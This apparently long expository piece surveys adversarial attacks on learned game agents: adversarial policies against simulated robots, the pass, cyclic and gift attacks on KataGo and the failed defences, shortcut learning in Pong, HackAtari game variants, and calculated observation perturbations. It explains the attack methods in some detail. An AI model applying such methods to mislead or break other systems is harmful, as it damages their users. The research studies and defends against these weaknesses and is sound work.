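In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shootout and two kinds of sumo wrestling. Most earlier attacks on learned agents had altered the victim's input directly, which a real attacker can seldom do. The adversarial opponents in this study could influence what the victim observed only by moving their own bodies.

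Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, and got a reward only for winning. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary that played as blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86% of its games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%.

To find out why, the team made a masked version of the runner. The normal runner receives data about its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. In the masked version, the team replaced the opponent's positions with fixed values typical of the start of a game, so the runner got no information about what the blocker was doing.

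| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Putting a bucket over a Skyrim shopkeeper's head helps a thief by taking away information the shopkeeper needs. Masking the runner so that it can't see the blocker also takes away information, but against the adversary the runner goes from losing most games to winning 99% of them. The runner had learned to adjust its movements to the blocker's posture, and the adversary had found postures that made it adjust disastrously. Masking also makes the runner lose far more often to an ordinary blocker, which it needs to dodge. Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner could never expect to do worse by having more information.

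Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls. The victims had also never trained against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, but these opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner. They won 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts, perhaps because a limp goalkeeper still wins whenever the kicker misses.

The attack was less effective in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more power when it controls more of the victim's input. The humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers, compared with 15 for the four-legged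 robot. Their explanation is plausible, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner trained only against the adversary could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners then won at least as often as the first one had. They had to use a different method, lying on the ground and physically tripping the runner, which suggests that the retrained runners were harder to confuse.

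These robots were clumsy by human standards, and a better agent might not have had the same weakness. So several of the same researchers next attacked a program that plays far better than any person.

### KataGo, search and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

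KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo normally combines the network with a tree search. Each step of the search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. KataGo then uses the network's evaluation of that position to update its estimates for the moves leading to it. The number of visits is roughly the number of these steps KataGo takes before it chooses a move.

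Without search, KataGo plays the move its network suggests and is about as good as a top-100 European player. It is much stronger than the best human players when it searches with 4,096 visits per move, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). A win rate against KataGo therefore means little without the number of visits.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

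Wang and colleagues started their adversary with random weights and trained it in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also used tree search, but whenever the search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's network. A program in self-play can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy, but those predictions would be wrong against KataGo. With KataGo's network supplying the replies, the adversary could find moves that were good against the way KataGo actually plays, even if any sensible player would have punished them.

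This search had two main versions. The faster one assumes that KataGo plays without searching. The exact one simulates KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The team mostly used the faster version, with 600 visits for the adversary. The attacker has to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone can do by downloading KataGo, but doesn't need to inspect the network's internal numbers.

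An adversary that started as a random network would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little. The team therefore trained it first against an early version from KataGo's training, moved on to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in areas KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones as captured before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, it got no points for an area until it had captured the stones there. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

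The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary still won 88% of games using the exact search, but only 15% using the search that needs less computation.

The pass attack is rather weak evidence of bad play, because it depends on a scoring convention. It was also easy to fix. The team added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

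### The cyclic attack

The team repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary with a very different method, the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it, as a good player might.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it. It plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

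For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Unlike the shopkeeper's mistake, this one isn't caused by missing information, because KataGo receives the position of every stone.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
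| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo only gradually, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The win rates in the last two rows are imprecise because 36 wins in 50 games is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 84%.

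Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later paper by some of the same researchers gave a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%. Timbers and colleagues had already trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program. That opponent won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits, but it was unclear whether the copy was better than the best human players.

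Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own didn't help and may have hurt. That fits a player that relies on one trap, since a generally good player would benefit from looking further ahead.

### Other programs, and a person

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to human amateurs should win almost no games against programs this strong.

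People transferred the attack to other programs much better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs.

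Unlike OpenAI's retired Dota bot, KataGo remained available, and people could learn to exploit its weakness and teach others to do the same. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before. Skilled players can evidently use a public agent for years and miss a serious flaw if nobody looks for it in the right way.

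### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

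Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. They examined KataGo's later networks, which had at least twice as much of this special training. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the copy trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved copy.

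The third defence was a new program that used a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

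| Defended network | Attack | Victim's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training, as share of victim's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
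| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Same bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic attack ("atari") | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Same "atari" attack | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, unchanged | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary after more training | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

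The hand-made positions protected KataGo against the attack they were based on, but by then the adversaries were using rings of other shapes or with other stones inside.

The nine rounds also protected well against known attacks, and with moderate search each new victim usually beat every earlier adversary. But the victim from the last round still lost to the adversary trained after it. A separate adversary, trained without access to the victims from the intermediate rounds, also found a winning cyclic attack, though the attack nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The undefended version won 66% of ordinary games against the defended one when both had 4,096 visits.

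Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too. The transformer lost a few games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Most of the 467% was training the adversary had already received against KataGo, and the extra training took less computation than the transformer's own 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits, the transformer was only about as good as top human players, so beating it is less impressive than beating KataGo.

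### The gift attack

All but one of the successful attacks in the table involve rings. The exception, the gift attack, exploits superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here superko forbids it. This gives the adversary time to rescue a large group that should have died.

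KataGo's training had included superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves they forbid. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo gave away the decisive stones at moves 344 and 366.

Pelrine copied the gift attack when KataGo had a single visit. He failed several times at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo made no gift even after he set up the position. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with one cyclic attack at 512 visits, but only three with the bigger ring at 4,096 visits. Whether a person can use an attack therefore depends on more than how often a program wins with it.

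### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because KataGo's copies evaluate positions the same way KataGo does. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so neither learns that it was in danger. The one-on-one Dota bot probably couldn't counter creep pulling for a similar reason.

They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the type of network, and they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. A direct test would compare KataGo with an equally strong program trained another way, such as in a league like AlphaStar's.

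Self-play also can't easily explain why the defended networks kept losing. During the nine rounds, the victim played many games against adversaries that specialised in capturing rings. It learned to beat each one and then lost to a ring with a different arrangement of stones inside. A person can easily defend against all these variants by capturing the inner group before the ring falls. So besides lacking practice, the network seems to learn much narrower lessons from it than a person would.

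### Non-transitivity

A game is transitive if one ranking of the players correctly predicts who beats whom. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard non-transitive example. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that games people enjoy have both transitive and non-transitive parts. They pictured all the strategies in a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of non-transitivity at each skill level as its width. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide at fairly low levels of skill and narrow again near perfect play.

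Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide part exists. Suppose each player can use early moves to send an n-bit message before the game is decided. One can then write 2ⁿ strategies that beat one another in any pattern, including a single cycle. Each strategy encodes its own number in its first moves, decodes its opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose as the pattern requires. In Go, n is at least 1,000, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But a strategy that sometimes loses on purpose is weak, so the proof doesn't apply to strong players. For them, Czarnecki and colleagues relied on the hypothesis, supported by data from nine games, that cycles shrink as skill rises. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

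KataGo's adversary is hard to reconcile with this. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. In the strict version of the spinning top, strategies belong to layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The adversary can't be in a layer below KataGo, because it beats KataGo, or in a layer above the amateurs, because it loses to them. KataGo therefore can't be in a higher layer than the amateurs, so all three must share a layer.

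A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the top narrows only near perfect play, and that KataGo may be far from perfect even though it is far better than people. The hypothesis could then still be true, but it would be much less reassuring, because superhuman skill would not be evidence that an agent had left the wide part. The xiangqi data are also a poor test of this point. Ordinary players try to beat everybody, so a sample of them is unlikely to include an opponent that was built to beat one champion and loses to beginners.

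### Did the defences make attacks harder?

The team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that new attacks on the defended networks took more computation to find. In the discussion below it, KataGo's developer added that the "atari" and transformer attacks still targeted ring-shaped groups, and he suspected that the variant each adversary used had little significance. On that view, KataGo has a few weaknesses that are hard to remove rather than many unrelated ones.

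The figures partly support the claim about compute. The adversary with the bigger ring took 3,671 GPU-days to train, against 2,223 for the original, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits where the original had won 97%. But the compute used to train KataGo had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attack's compute hardly changed as a share of KataGo's. Attacks on victims with little search didn't need more compute than before. The gift adversary took only 1,865 GPU-days, and the "atari" adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo.

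Increasing search made a clearer difference. Several attacks that worked well at 512 visits were almost useless at higher visit counts, a real gain for a user who has time for the extra search. But more search isn't a complete defence, because some cyclic attacks still worked at 65,536 visits.

The computation needed to produce attacks also affects the defender. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program could perhaps become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but this would require a way to produce them with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with one candidate, MADRID, which looks for difficult situations without training an opponent.

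### Newer versions of KataGo

The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. According to the log on KataGo's training site, the project released the first of a larger and stronger series that month. Contributors added still stronger networks in March and April 2026. KataGo has since adopted transformers, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Nobody seems to have published an attack on any of these networks or a test showing that they are robust.

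The new networks' higher ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they don't show whether the cyclic weakness remains. Switching to transformers may help, but the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that the switch alone will remove the weakness.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a match in July 2026, losing the first game and winning the next two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). The conditions favoured him. He started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he settled large areas early so that KataGo had less room to catch up. He won with excellent ordinary Go from a winning position, so the match is weak evidence about whether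 the cyclic attack still works.

### Weakness or sabotage?

Go is a zero-sum game, so an adversary can make KataGo lose only by winning. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, so an adversary can ruin the victim's result by refusing to help. This reveals nothing about the victim, because nobody could do well with such a partner.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They exclude it by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning its policy must be the best reply to at least one policy a partner could have. In the following invented game, two people meet in a corridor and both get the score shown.

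| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner blocks the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim keeps right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always blocks the way. A rational adversary can't, because blocking is never the best reply to any partner. If the victim always keeps left, the rational adversary keeps right, which would be the best reply to a different partner. The victim scores 0, but it can learn to do better, because picking a side at random would average ½ against any rational partner.

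To train such adversaries, Lauffer and colleagues give each one a practice partner called a manipulator, which they discard after training. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator changes its own play so that the adversary picks up habits that will clash with the victim's. In games like Go, restricting the adversary to pursuing its own score changes nothing, because its best reply to the victim is already to make the victim lose.

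One test of the method used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The victim always acted as if the cooks would move around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move out of the way. A new human partner could easily go anticlockwise too, so the weakness is worth fixing.

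In a second game, two agents earned rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. The unrestricted attack reduced every victim's score to 0 by collecting no coins, so its results couldn't be used to tell good victims from bad ones. The rational attacks' results could, but they differed for the victim trained by self-play. That victim had scored 0.98 in training and scored 0.96 against one rational attack. It scored 0.16 against another, which searches for partners that do well with a different agent but badly with the victim. An agent trained with a version of that second method scored about 0.85 against both attacks. If the researchers had run only the first rational attack, the self-play victim would have looked more robust than this agent.

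## Controlled experiments: changing what a learned agent sees

An adversarial policy can put a learned agent in strange situations only through its own moves in the game. A researcher who controls the game program can directly change what the agent sees, by recolouring a car or hiding a paddle, while leaving the task almost unchanged. If the agent then fails, the researcher knows which change caused the failure.

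### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, are the most common test for reinforcement learning. An agent usually receives the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points, so the agent's final margin can range from −21 to 21. Trained agents usually win by 15 points or more.

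Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Pong agents whose decisions a person can read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance, and picks an action with a decision tree. One tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the vertical position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

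This works because the opponent is a scripted agent that follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the correlation between the heights of its paddle and the ball is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

The team then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Their own agents and ordinary neural networks both dropped to about the level of random play. They had been using the opponent's paddle as a shortcut, a cue that predicted success in training but that the task doesn't depend on. Training couldn't correct this, because an agent that followed the paddle would have earned nearly the same reward as one that followed the ball.

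The Pong agent could still see the ball and its own paddle, which is enough to return a shot, whereas a bucket on a Skyrim shopkeeper's head blocks his view.

Importance maps, a common way of inspecting networks, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the picture that most affect a network's decision, but don't show how the network uses each part. Here they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. The team fixed the fault in their readable agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. This repair requires a person to know which object is safe to ignore, which is easy in Pong but much harder in a game where the opponent's position matters.

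### Making Atari games easier

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In the road-crossing game Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns the cars black. In Pong, the code checks the ball's direction at each step. If the ball is heading for the agent, the code writes the opponent's previous position back into memory, so the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

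Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used these edits to test agents on 32 variants of 17 games. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier or only alter its appearance, because a low score on a harder game could reflect the added difficulty. The agents had trained on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and could not learn during the test.

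To check that the variants were easy, the team recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant for 15. The table lists scores on the original game first, then on the variant. PPO and IMPALA are widely used training methods.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still after each return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
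| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
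| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games they played. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA held up best of the agents that learned from raw pixels, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, agents trained with three other methods typically scored 0 when the cars were parked and the chicken only had to cross the road.

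A variant could also raise an agent's score. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, while PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,000.

### Reading the human comparison

The people in this study were beginners, and most of their scores on the original games were far below the agents'. Delfosse and colleagues therefore compare changes in performance, after subtracting what random play would score:

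change = [(variant score − random score on the variant) − (original score − random score on the original)] ÷ (original score − random score on the original)

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent's lead over random play falls from 38.6 points in ordinary Pong to 5.6 in the modified version, a drop of 85%. People's lead rises from 5.4 points to 8.4, an increase of about 55%. After its drop, the agent was roughly as good as a person who had just learned ordinary Pong. The study therefore shows that people adapt better to the change, but not that they are better players.

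The people always played the variant last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning while they played it, so some of their improvement probably has nothing to do with the variant being easy. Practice and learning don't explain why the agents got so much worse, though.

A better objection is that some zeros have another cause. Delfosse and colleagues had already trained PPO agents directly on several variants in *HackAtari*, which shows what PPO can achieve on them.

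| Variant | Agent trained on the original | Agent trained on the variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, opponent stands still | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, with one arm | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, PPO could learn the variant, so the original agent's low score comes from what it had learned before. In the last two rows, PPO scored nothing even after training on the easier game. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Without monkeys, the agent rarely or never reached anything that earned points, so it had nothing to learn from. This failure reflects a flaw in the reward as much as brittleness in the agent. In the study where they discovered the Pong shortcut,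 Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and their agents then completed the level.

The strongest evidence of brittleness is probably from River Raid, a shooting game set over a river. After a colour change, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, while random play scored 1,476. All five training methods with results for this variant did worse than random play. The colour change barely affected PPO agents that received simple masks marking where the objects were instead of the coloured picture. One of them scored 7,958 before the change and 7,850 after.

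### Positions measured from the player

If agents learn shortcuts because of the kind of input they get, a better kind might prevent this. Lists of objects help with colours, but some lists give positions measured from a corner of the screen. With these, an agent that has learned to fetch an item five pixels to its right on one platform has to relearn the move on the next, because all the coordinates are different.

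In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtract the player's position from every object's position. If the player is at (4, 3) and an item is at (9, 3), the agent receives (5, 0). If the whole scene moves 20 pixels to the right, the positions become (24, 3) and (29, 3), but the agent still receives (5, 0). Because the input is the same, the policy's output is the same too, however the network was trained.

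They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on altered versions without further training. The table's two agents with object lists use the same type of network.

| What the agent receives | Loss on HackAtari variants | Loss when the whole picture shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, measured from the screen's corner | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, measured from the player | 4% | about 1% |

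Switching to player-relative positions also roughly doubled the typical score on the original games, from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is expert human play.

This is real progress, but the program took object positions from the game's memory, so the agent never had to find objects in an image. A person also has to choose the right reference point. In a chasing game built for the study, the agent made 22.4 catches when the program measured positions from the player and 20.7 when it measured them from the target. It made only 1.4 when the program measured from a fixed landmark, because that just shifts the origin of the map's coordinates.

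The 7% for the pixel agent is surprising after the collapses in the 2025 study. The two studies used different games, trained their agents for different lengths of time, and calculated losses differently. Both also report an interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps a few extreme scores from distorting the average, but if an agent collapsed in two games out of ten, it could leave both collapses out.

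In *JAXtari*, published later that month, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch and tested PPO agents on variants of 15 of them. Scores fell on most variants, including some that only swapped the pictures of objects. The team also mention that agents trained on the original games can't simply be moved to the rebuilt ones, because small differences in the programs or their random numbers are enough to disrupt the agents' play.

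They warn that some changes are not fair tests because they alter the goal or the best way to play. Their agents used PPO, a method from 2017, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. They suggest testing vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on such variants to see whether general knowledge of the world helps.

### Small changes chosen to do harm

Turning a boxer red is a visible change that nobody designed to hurt the agent, but a much smaller change can do as much damage if someone calculates it for that purpose. Researchers first found this in image classifiers. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that it also applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

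The attacker may change each number in the observation by at most a small amount, ε. In a standard method, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each number would make the agent's decision worse, then moves it by ε in that direction.

This is powerful because an observation contains so many numbers. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 inputs. Suppose (with invented figures) that a network's preference for an action is a weighted sum of its inputs, that each weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and that ε is 0.01. If the attacker moves every input in the harmful direction, the preference shifts by

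28,224 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 14.1

If each input instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical shift is √28,224 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 168 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.08. The calculated change has 168 times the effect, although both look like the same faint noise. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the effects add up in a similar way. An agent can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

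One defence is to train the network so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Nakanishi and colleagues explain why this isn't enough with the example of two bridges across a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog, because a slight error about one's position on the narrow bridge is fatal. An agent trained this way would make only slight errors, but it would still choose the narrow bridge. To be safe, it has to plan for unreliable observations from the start.

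Attackers can plan ahead too. Since 2021, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attackers to harm the agent over a whole episode. Such an attacker may leave the agent alone until it reaches the narrow bridge.

### Averages that hide collapses

How robust an agent appears depends on how hard someone tries to break it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) measured this effect in simulated robots learning to run or hop. Earlier studies typically tested each agent against 30 to 200 trained attackers. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, covering three types of attacker and many combinations of training settings.

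Their first finding is that an attacker's strength depends on which agent it attacks. They took six defended agents, trained 432 attackers of one type against each, and picked out the settings that produced the strongest 5%. These settings had little in common from one agent to the next. If a researcher reuses settings tuned against one agent to attack another, the second agent may look robust only because nobody has tuned an attack for it.

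Ranking agents by average results can also put the wrong one first. Among five agents facing the 432 attackers, one never collapsed. Another agent ranked first by both mean and median, although some attackers made it fail catastrophically. An invented example with 100 attackers shows how this happens.

| | Score against most attackers | Score against the 3 strongest | Mean | Median | Mean of the worst 3% |
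| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 4,000 | 100 | 3,883 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Agent B | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A real attacker would use one of the three attacks that work, so agent B is the safer choice. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting both the lowest score and the mean of the worst few per cent of scores. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate had the same weakness as agent A's mean.

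Their results for two of the robots show the difference between ordinary and worst-case performance. Advis, the team's own training method, estimates how the agent would do under attack by reweighting experience already collected. The other methods are earlier defences.

| Robot | Defence | Score without attack | Score against the strongest attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 |
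| Half-cheetah | Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| Half-cheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Walker | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Walker | Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 |

For both robots, the defence that scored best in normal conditions scored worst under attack. Scores also depended on the type of attacker. The walker trained with PA-ATLA still scored 4,701 points against the strongest attacker of one type, but another type reduced its score to 1,624. Testing against only the first type would have made the defence look successful.

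The evidence for Advis is weaker than the evidence about testing. Its lead over Radial on the half-cheetah is small, and its score on the walker varied a lot between episodes. The team also chose each method's final settings using the same attackers that produced the published scores, so new attackers might do more damage. This search took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each robot, but, as with exploitability in Go, it can only show that an agent is at least this weak.

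### The same model with another interface

What an agent observes also depends on the software that connects it to the task. For a large AI model playing a game, this software typically determines what form the screen arrives in, how much of the past the model sees and how it enters its moves. Changing the software can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures from ARC Prize, which makes the test, that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model could solve the whole test, but someone who saw only the standard result could conclude that nearly a third of it was beyond the model.

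An adapted setup can change several things at once, such as how the model keeps track of earlier moves, so the gap doesn't show that the model misread the screen in the standard setup. Only a test that changes these things one at a time could separate their effects. The gap still means that a score reflects both the model and its interface, so a comparison between two models is hard to interpret if each had a different setup.

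The same test is good evidence that newer models cope better with unfamiliar situations. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, besides Astra's 70.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These models adapt far better than a Pong network that fails when its opponent stands still. But the test measures how well a model works out something new, and nobody in it tries to mislead the model, so a model could score 100% and still click on a deceptive window that someone had placed on its screen.

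### Opponents who adapt

Changing what an agent observes is a good way to find out what it relies on, because everything else can stay the same. Win rates alone would not have shown that the Pong agents were relying on the opponent's paddle.

These tests also let the attacker do things that an opponent in a real match may not be able to do. A Pong player can't make their paddle invisible or adjust 28,224 pixels, but they can stand still after each return, the change that lowered PPO's score from 18 to −15. A weakness found by editing the game can therefore become an exploit that uses only legal moves. A tester can check for this by looking for a way to produce the same observation through ordinary play.

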